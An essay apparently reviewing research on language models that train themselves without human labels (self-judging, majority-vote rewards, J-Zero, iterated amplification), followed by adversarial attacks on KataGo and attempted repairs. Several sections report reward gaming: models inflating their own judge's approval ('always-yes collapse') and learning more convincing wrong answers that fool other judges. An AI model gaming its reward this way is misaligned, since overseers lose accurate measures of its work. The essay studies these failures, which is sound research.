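A model might be able to train itself without human raters if it could judge answers better than it writes them, as a participant in the "ChatGPT-Zero" discussion suggested. Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) give evidence for this condition in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*. They asked models from Google's FLAN-T5 family to write sentences using a given set of words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw". People decided which sentences were acceptable. Each model then judged its own sentences, answering yes or no.

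The two smaller models were right 15 percentage points more often when judging than when writing. The smallest, with 780 million parameters, wrote an acceptable sentence 27% of the time and judged correctly 42% of the time.

These two percentages are not comparable, because a judge could be right half the time by tossing a coin and 73% of the time by always answering "no". The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, scored 60% for writing and 66% for judging, so as a judge it did only slightly better than always answering "yes".

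As with the taxi dispatcher, the judge's usefulness depends on how often it accepts good sentences compared with bad ones. The smallest model would have been right 42% of the time if it had accepted every good sentence and 79% of the bad ones, which would have helped somewhat, or if it had accepted about 67% of both, which would not have helped at all.

Pang and colleagues also tested whether the judgements improve answers. The model answered reasoning questions from the BigBench-hard set, judged each answer, and tried again when it marked one wrong. Accuracy rose from 50.7% to 57.2% on puzzles about the order of three objects, but fell from 13.7% to 10.6% on puzzles that require tracking five objects as they change places.

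They then trained the model with its own judgements as the reward, which raised average accuracy on BigBench-hard from 31.23% to 37.09%. The training used the questions without their correct answers, and the final test compared the model's answers with known solutions. This is good evidence that self-judgement can help somewhat, at least with small models that start far from perfect.

### Noise and bias in the judge

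Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, gives a general theory of when such training helps. He describes every self-improving system as a loop in which a generator produces outputs, a verifier scores them and an updater changes the generator. He proves that the system can't improve on average unless the scores carry some information. He also derives a sufficient condition for improvement, the variance inequality, which holds when the combined noise from the generator and verifier is small enough.

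A standard calculation for climbing a hill with noisy directions gives a simple condition of this kind. Suppose true quality rises with a slope of 1 in the best direction. On average, the update points that way with strength ρ, which is high if the verifier's scores agree with true quality. Sampling adds noise with variance σ_G², and the verifier's random errors add noise with variance σ_V². If the slope changes by at most L per unit of distance, a step of size η has an expected gain of at least

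ηρ − ½Lη²(ρ² + σ_G² + σ_V²)

With ρ = 0.5, L = 1 and a total noise variance of 4, this is positive for any step smaller than about 0.24. Doubling the noise variance lowers that limit to about 0.12. Noise therefore slows learning, but smaller steps or more samples can compensate for it. If ρ is zero or negative, the formula doesn't guarantee a gain at any step size, so a judge that consistently scores wrong answers above right ones is a worse problem than one that makes random mistakes.

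Chojecki argues that self-correction usually stalls because a model judges its own work about as noisily as it writes. In his theory, ρ can also fall during training, as the generator learns to produce answers the verifier overrates. He advises strengthening the verifier rather than the generator. The theory is hard to apply because measuring ρ requires knowing the true quality of some answers, and people resort to self-judgement mostly when they don't know it.

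### Majority votes as rewards

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, replaces the judge with a vote. The model answers each question many times, and a program treats the most common final answer as correct and rewards every attempt that reached it. This requires no reference answers, and the paper reports gains even for models that had already gone through extensive reasoning training.

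Suppose a model faces ten questions. On seven of them, 60% of its attempts are right. On the other three, 40% are right and the rest all give the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 54%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 70%, but the model now always gets the other three questions wrong.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the most common answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named for cases where a wrong consensus reinforces itself in this way.

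Collecting more votes doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the error of a vote into chance variation and the bias of the model's own majority. More votes reduce only the chance variation. If each attempt is right with probability 0.6 and there are only two possible answers, the majority is right about 79% of the time with 15 votes and about 98% with 101. If the probability is 0.4, those figures are about 21% and 2%.

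In the example with ten questions, accuracy levels off at 70%. Real models can get worse, because training on one question also changes the answers to others. A model could even earn the full reward by answering "1" to every question, since every vote would be unanimous. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* reports that performance collapses when training on majority votes continues long enough.

R-Zero, a system in which one copy of a model writes problems for another, also uses majority votes. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that R-Zero raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 10.42% to 14.92% but made the model worse at following instructions and at conversation. In tests reported in *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), R-Zero's average score peaked after two rounds and then declined. This is probably in part because the problems get harder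 as training proceeds, which makes the majority less reliable.

### When the judge is part of the model

When a separate reward model scores a generator's text, training can raise the score only by changing what the generator writes. If the same network both writes and judges, training can also raise the score by making the network give the same text a higher score.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, observed this in a model that learned to follow instructions. They turned each request into a checklist. For example, a request might ask for three bullet points and a mention of Paris, and forbid the word "travel". A language model judged each item, and the reward was the share it approved, so an answer got 2/3 if the judge approved two of the three items. The final test, IFEval, checked instruction-following with fixed rules, so it didn't depend on the judge.

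When a model checked its own answers without any safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 training steps, while its reward kept rising. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse", because the judge ends up approving almost every item. Good and bad answers then get nearly the same reward, so the model has nothing left to learn from. To stabilise training, they gave the judge examples with correct labels and penalised it for approving too much. The labels give the method outside information it would otherwise lack. With a separate language model as the checker, the checklist method improved IFEval scores by up to 11.1 points.

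Zhou found similar inflation even when judges that had not changed evaluated the inflated answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school arithmetic problems and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. It then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

Here the model had learned to write more convincing mistakes. Other models, which took no part in the training, also accepted more of its wrong answers afterwards:

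| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the original model) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Three model families, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

The wrong answers were shorter on average and no more elaborate. They were neatly organised but had errors in the arithmetic. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones and kept everything else the same, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

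The experiment exaggerates the danger for a capable model, because the generator had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The gap between the acceptance rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When a model of the same size could reason in writing, it was right 84% of the time, and training produced a gap of only 9 percentage points.

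Telling the judge to recompute the answer before giving its verdict had little effect. It still accepted 72% of the wrong answers, apparently because seeing the proposed answer influenced its calculation. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%.

This remedy works because the judge could solve about 93% of the problems itself, so it can correct a generator that solves fewer. But a judge that accepts only answers matching its own will reject a correct answer to any problem it gets wrong, so it can't improve the generator beyond the judge's own ability. The remedy also requires questions with a single right answer, which excludes jokes and summaries.

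### A judge that learns from reference solutions

It is easier to find a mistake in an argument when you can compare it with a correct solution. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, used this to train a better judge. They showed one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the reference solution and asked it to criticise an attempt. A second copy saw only the attempt and learned to produce the same criticism. After training, the second copy could judge attempts at new problems without seeing the reference solutions.

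The generator writes a solution, and the judge either accepts it or explains what is wrong. If the judge rejects it, the generator tries again, for up to 20 rounds. On hard mathematics problems, the generator reached 27.4% accuracy with the trained judge and 20.6% with the untrained one. It reached 5.5% on a harder set, made up of problems on which all 32 of the model's initial attempts had failed. Without a judge, a model four times as large scored 17.8% on the first set and 2.7% on the harder one. On the hardest science questions, accuracy was 1.5% without a judge, 2.1% with an untrained judge and 21.0% with the trained judge.

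Wu and Raghunathan then trained the generator itself inside this loop, starting from one that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on a first attempt, with no judge present, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the harder ones. The generator evidently learned something from the judge's comments that it had not learned from right-or-wrong rewards alone.

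Training used outside information in two ways: the judge learned from reference solutions, and the generator was rewarded for matching the known final answer. In a variant without reference solutions, the generator criticised its own work, and its first-attempt score still rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% for the full method. But its reward still depended on known answers. The final tests also used known answers, so a lenient judge couldn't inflate the results. The method is therefore an improvement on R1-Zero's kind of training, and the results are weak evidence about tasks without a checkable answer.

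### Preferring answers written with a hint

G-Zero tries to train without any judge. One model, the Proposer, writes a question and a hint. A second, the Generator, answers the question once with the hint and once without it. The Generator then trains to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint, so that it learns to write such answers without a hint.

The Proposer earns a reward for hints that make the unaided answer look less likely. If q is the question, h the hint, and a_1 to a_T are the tokens of the unaided answer, the reward is

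δ = (1/T) Σ [log P(a_t | q, a_1…a_(t−1)) − log P(a_t | q, h, a_1…a_(t−1))]

A hint that halves the probability of every token gives δ = log 2, or about 0.69. If the Generator has already learned what the hint contains, its probabilities hardly change and δ stays close to zero. As the Generator improves, the Proposer has to produce hints containing information the Generator hasn't yet learned. Penalties for long hints and repeated questions remove two easy ways to raise the reward.

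However, δ measures how much a hint changes the answer, not how much it improves it. A hint to answer in rhyme, for example, could make the original wording very unlikely without making the answer better. Huang and colleagues prove that the method improves an idealised version of the Generator, but only if the answers written with hints are usually better. To make this more likely, they discard the half of the examples with the highest δ, where a hint may have revealed the solution or pushed the answer too far from the model's normal style.

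After two rounds, the average score rose from 33.95% to 35.43% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 42.77% to 43.90% for a Llama model of the same size. Four of the seven scores in each average come from marking the same IFEval answers in different ways, so the average is a poor measure of overall ability. The Qwen model's score on the 2025 AIME rose more, from 7.19% to 12.40%, even though 70% of the training questions were about writing, advice and other subjects outside mathematics and code.

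The only outside information in the loop was a set of human-written instructions, including a list of task types, and some rules for removing defective answers. The mathematics scores came from known answers and the IFEval scores from fixed rules. A larger Qwen model judged the conversation test, in which the Llama model improved from 24.12% to 27.86% and the Qwen model fell from 8.94% to 8.47%. None of these tests used the training signal δ, so the gains are real, but small, and two rounds don't show whether they would continue.

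### Iterated amplification

Long before G-Zero, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed keeping AlphaGo Zero's structure but replacing its source of improvement. In this structure, a network learns to imitate a slower process that uses the network itself. In his 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano calls the general version iterated capability amplification.

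Suppose a city official has to decide whether to build a tram line, and has an assistant, A, that can answer only simple questions. She asks A what the line would cost, how many people would use it and whether buses would be cheaper, and then combines the answers. A trains to predict her conclusion directly from the original question. In the next round, A can answer harder questions in one step, so she can make harder decisions with its help. A corresponds to AlphaGo Zero's network, and the official's work with many calls to A corresponds to the tree search.

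Christiano proposed this because nobody knows how to write a reward function that faithfully captures what people want. Amplification instead gets its training signal from a person's judgement of how to divide a question and combine the answers. He hoped that if A began with roughly the right aims, letting it "think longer" would make it more capable without changing those aims. A commenter objected that the aims might not survive the training step, in which A learns to imitate the slower process.

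In the post, Christiano describes AlphaGo Zero's amplification as Monte Carlo tree search plus "using a rollout to see who wins". The original AlphaGo used rollouts (quick simulated games) in its search, but Silver and colleagues state that AlphaGo Zero did not. Christiano's description makes sense if "rollout" means the whole self-play game, since v learns to predict the result of that game.

The result of the game is also where the analogy is weakest. Another commenter pointed out that even a badly played game of Go has a winner. If the official divides her question badly, or A gives three plausible but wrong answers, nothing in the loop reveals the mistake. A participant suggested that the process still has a reliable basis, because people answer the simplest questions without A. Someone replied that this is true when people supply the training data, but not when A simulates the whole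 process by itself.

### Ten rounds with a judge that also learns

Chu and colleagues built a version of amplification into J-Zero. A Challenger writes requests meant to be difficult for the Solver, the Solver learns to answer them, and a reward model called the Judge scores the answers. Most such systems keep the judge fixed, but J-Zero also trains it in every round, using pairs of answers for which the researchers assume they know in advance which answer is better.

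In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has practised answering. In the other, the Challenger divides a request into three to five simpler tasks, the Solver does each one, and the Challenger combines the results. This combined answer counts as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt. The labels don't depend on the Judge's output, so the Judge can't simply reinforce its own errors.

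To check the labels, Chu and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the answers. Its choices matched 87.9% of the first kind of label at the start and about 66% later. For the second kind, they matched only 21.1% in the first round. Dividing a request into parts usually made the answer worse until the fourth round, when the Solver could do the parts reliably enough, so in the early rounds amplification trained the Judge to prefer the worse answer. Agreement later rose to between 70% and 80%.

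The table shows average scores for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each at its best round.

| Version | Tests with checkable answers | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a fixed Judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

G-Zero and R-Zero peaked after two rounds, while J-Zero was still improving when the experiment ended after ten. With a fixed Judge, J-Zero matched the full version for three rounds and then levelled off. This supports the view that a judge stops being useful once all the generator's answers meet its standard.

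Most of the gain didn't depend on training the Judge further, though. With a fixed Judge, J-Zero still achieved about 82% of its improvement on checkable tests and 60% on open-ended ones. Its Judge was an existing reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the series was trained on 26 million preference pairs, which people helped select and label. The "zero data" in J-Zero's full title therefore refers only to the loop. R-Zero and G-Zero had no such reward model, so part of J-Zero's lead over them probably comes from those human preferences.

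The final score on the checkable tests doesn't depend on the Judge. It comes from known answers and fixed rules, with another language model helping to recognise equivalent answers. Two other language models, also separate from the Judge, scored the open-ended tests. They may still share some of the Judge's biases, just as Zhou's judges from different families favoured the same wrong answers, so the larger gain on these tests is harder to trust. Nobody reported asking people which answers they preferred.

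The comparison has other weaknesses. Chu and colleagues used the test scores to decide when to stop each method, so all the reported scores are somewhat inflated. The Solver trained for only 15 steps per round, or 150 steps over ten rounds, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. J-Zero's results were also much weaker with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whose average rose from 44.13 to 46.02 on checkable tests and from 16.97 to 17.32 on open-ended tests.

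A simpler way to make pairs with a known order is to damage a response. In *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this by, for example, removing required content or adding unsupported claims. They used the pairs to choose among programs that judge responses, comparing the programs on the type of damage each detected least well and keeping the best. This rule could favor a program with a lower average over one that missed a type of damage completely.

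The chosen program guides one revision of each response and decides whether to keep it. With an 8-billion-parameter model, an evaluator preferred the results to ordinary responses in 59% of comparisons on open-ended tasks, where 50% would mean no difference. On tasks with known answers, the average score rose from 36.06% to 38.48%. A larger model's responses helped to identify what the judging programs should look for, so this method also used some outside information. The model's parameters never changed, so without the judging program and its stored notes, the model would write no better than before.

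## KataGo's defeats: what winning against oneself does not test

The rules of Go always identify the right winner, whereas a language model that judges answers sometimes accepts wrong ones. Even so, a program that learns from those rules can still have serious weaknesses after long training. KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu published in 2019, is an example. It learns through self-play with AlphaGo Zero's training loop, plus some additions that speed up learning, such as predicting which player will own each point at the end. With search, it plays far better than any human in normal games.

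Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that beat KataGo in 97% of games, although amateurs can beat that program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

### An opponent trained against one player

In self-play, both sides learn. Wang and colleagues instead kept KataGo's network fixed and trained only its opponent, which they call the adversary. They trained the adversary only on its own moves, because training it on KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search uses its own network for both sides. The adversary could therefore find moves that work against KataGo but would fail against a good player.

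A program that starts with random moves loses every game to KataGo. The adversary therefore began against early versions of KataGo and advanced to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. Later, the researchers also let KataGo search further.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Training it took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It took one corner and left some hopeless stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the hopeless stones still counted and kept KataGo from scoring the territory around them. KataGo had trained under that rule, although the loss looks like a technicality.

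Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and trained a new adversary, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. This one won by capturing a large group of stones. It also beat KataGo without the restriction on passing:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's wins | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
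| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move, even on expensive home hardware. The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be between about 58% and 84%. More search clearly helps KataGo but does not prevent its defeats.

### The encircled group

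The adversary builds a group of stones and gets KataGo to surround it with a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. In Go, a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo fails to detect that its ring is running out of such points, and for most of the game it typically predicts a win with more than 99% confidence. It often detects the danger only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

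Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, learned the method from the adversary's games. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

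Other programs have the same weakness. People have used the method to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Tencent's FineArt. The adversary won 3.5% of its games against ELF and 6.1% against Leela without training against either. Those rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, so one would expect it to win none.

### Correct scores for the wrong games

The rules scored KataGo's training games correctly. The errors were in its value estimates, which game results can correct only for positions that occur in training. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about attempts to repair the weakness, a KataGo developer explains that encircled groups are rare in self-play, so there isn't enough data for KataGo to learn them well.

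Self-play has little reason to produce more, because an opponent with the same network also misjudges the ring as safe and doesn't attack it.

Suppose KataGo misjudges a position that arises in one self-play game in 100,000, and always loses from it when it should have won. Correcting the error would raise its win rate in self-play by at most 0.001 percentage points. AlphaGo Zero's 400-game test of each new network would have about a 0.4% chance of including such a position. But an opponent that could steer every game into that position would always win.

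KataGo's self-play games were scored correctly, but they covered too few of the positions an opponent could bring about. A reward model, by contrast, can fail because it gives a bad answer a high score. KataGo's developers in effect tested this explanation when they tried to repair the program. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the encirclement was already under way, without changing the scoring. The original adversary's results steadily worsened, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 simulations per move.

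### Repairs that protect against the last attack

That repair worked only until Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired versions, after which it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions and tried two other repairs. Each figure below is for an adversary trained after the repair.

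| Program and repair | Simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, with added positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more added positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

In the nine-round repair, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an adversary to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the adversary. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The final version usually beat every adversary it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train that version, won 81% of games against it when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move. At 4,096 simulations, the new adversary won 4%, so the repair provided some protection. Finding new attacks took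 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them, so continuing until no attacks were left would take a lot of computation.

All four adversaries in the table still used encirclement. In the comment under *Beyond the Board*, the developer lists many ways encircled groups can differ, such as the size of the ring, how many empty points it has left and whether the group inside can survive. Ten such features with two possibilities each would produce 1,024 kinds of position. People find the variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo can learn to defend against one and still lose to another.

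The transformer program was a test of whether KataGo's weakness came from its convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might learn a local test for a group's safety that fails on a large ring. A transformer can compare distant points directly. With 32,768 simulations per move, the transformer program reached about the level of the best humans, by Tseng and colleagues' estimate. It won two of three games against professionals but was just as vulnerable to encirclement as KataGo.

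Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because always playing an equal opponent that reasons the same way may discourage exploration. They acknowledge that the problem could lie in deep learning more generally. The rarity of encirclement in training can't alone explain the results of the nine-round repair, since that version of KataGo met it in a large share of its training games. It evidently also generalised poorly from one kind of ring to another. Both teams suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as the developers of the StarCraft program AlphaStar did, but neither has tested this in Go.

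Another weakness shows that self-play can cover even a familiar shape poorly. One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version at 512 simulations by inducing it to give away two stones. KataGo normally gets one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture in these games. According to the developer, the shape occurs fairly often in real games and is usually harmless, while the rule almost never affects the result. The network's predictions for these positions don't change when the rule does, so it has apparently never learned that the rule can matter there. Because the mistake takes only two or three moves to play out, search corrects it more easily than it corrects the encirclement weakness.

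Openings can have such gaps too. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a collection of games from this research, describes the "flying dagger", a complicated corner sequence that earlier programs were known to play badly. KataGo's developers fixed this with hand-made training positions. The transformer program didn't have those positions, and the weakness seems to have returned when the professional Ryan Li played the sequence against it.

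### Ratings from games between relatives

Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can represent this cycle. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo would put it more than 600 points above KataGo, but its losses to amateurs would put it below them.

Games between versions of one program can also inflate its rating. Silver and colleagues call this effect "self-play bias", and they included AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their ratings because of it. It presumably arises because a new version can gain points by exploiting its predecessor's habits, which doesn't help against anyone else. Suppose ten successive versions each gain 100 points against the one before but only 60 against people. The program's rating will rise by 1,000 points, while its lead over people will grow by only 600.

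The two matches correct the scale only for the older versions that played in them. AlphaGo Zero's rating came from games against other programs, so it doesn't directly measure the program's lead over people.

An earlier project let people choose which self-trained programs survived. *Evolution of Complexity in Real-World Domains* (Funes, 2001) describes evolved programs that played Tron against visitors to a website. In Tron, two players leave walls behind them as they move, and the first to hit a wall loses. In the original design, 1,000 programs played one another and supplied new players to a group of 100 that played people. Langdon's bibliography entry on the project records 22,494 games against people in the first two months, during which the programs' win rate rose from 28% to 35%.

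In *Adapting to the Real Problem*, Funes reports that over the whole experiment the system went from performing worse than 70% of its human opponents to ranking among the best 5%. Self-play had produced programs of very uneven quality, some excellent against people and others terrible. On average, they were weaker than the system as a whole, which used the human games to decide which programs to keep. Funes concludes that self-play alone would not have improved the system beyond their average level.

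Tron's rules also determine the winner exactly, so the difference again came from the opponents. Langdon's entry notes a problem with "live and let live" behaviour between evolved players, which presumably left them unprepared for people who attacked. The result doesn't set a general limit on self-play, because these were simple evolved programs, and AlphaGo Zero later became stronger than the best humans without playing any of them during training.

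### KataGo against the world's best player

These defeats are arguably weak evidence about KataGo's strength in ordinary play, since most opponents don't know the encirclement trick. A match in July 2026 supports this. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, but with a two-stone head start, worth roughly 18 points according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Press accounts of Shin's wins describe a long opening sequence, careful territorial play and a fight in the centre, but don't mention an encirclement trick.

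Before the match, Shin said it was currently impossible to beat AI in an even game, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. He lost the first game after his estimated chance of winning had briefly passed 99%. After winning the series, he told The Korea Times that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone handicap (*Humans strike back*, 2026).

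The reply is therefore right about ordinary play, where the best human can't match KataGo on equal terms. KataGo's defeats by encirclement don't change that, but they show that its win rate against strong players who play normally can't predict its results against someone looking for its errors. Pelrine beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine handicap stones, while a much stronger player needed a two-stone handicap to win two games out of three against KataGo. The versions and conditions differed, but hardly enough to explain the reversal.

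The match may also understate KataGo's lead. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Shin observed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. That could be another effect of self-play, because a trap that only a human would fall for doesn't work against a copy of the program.
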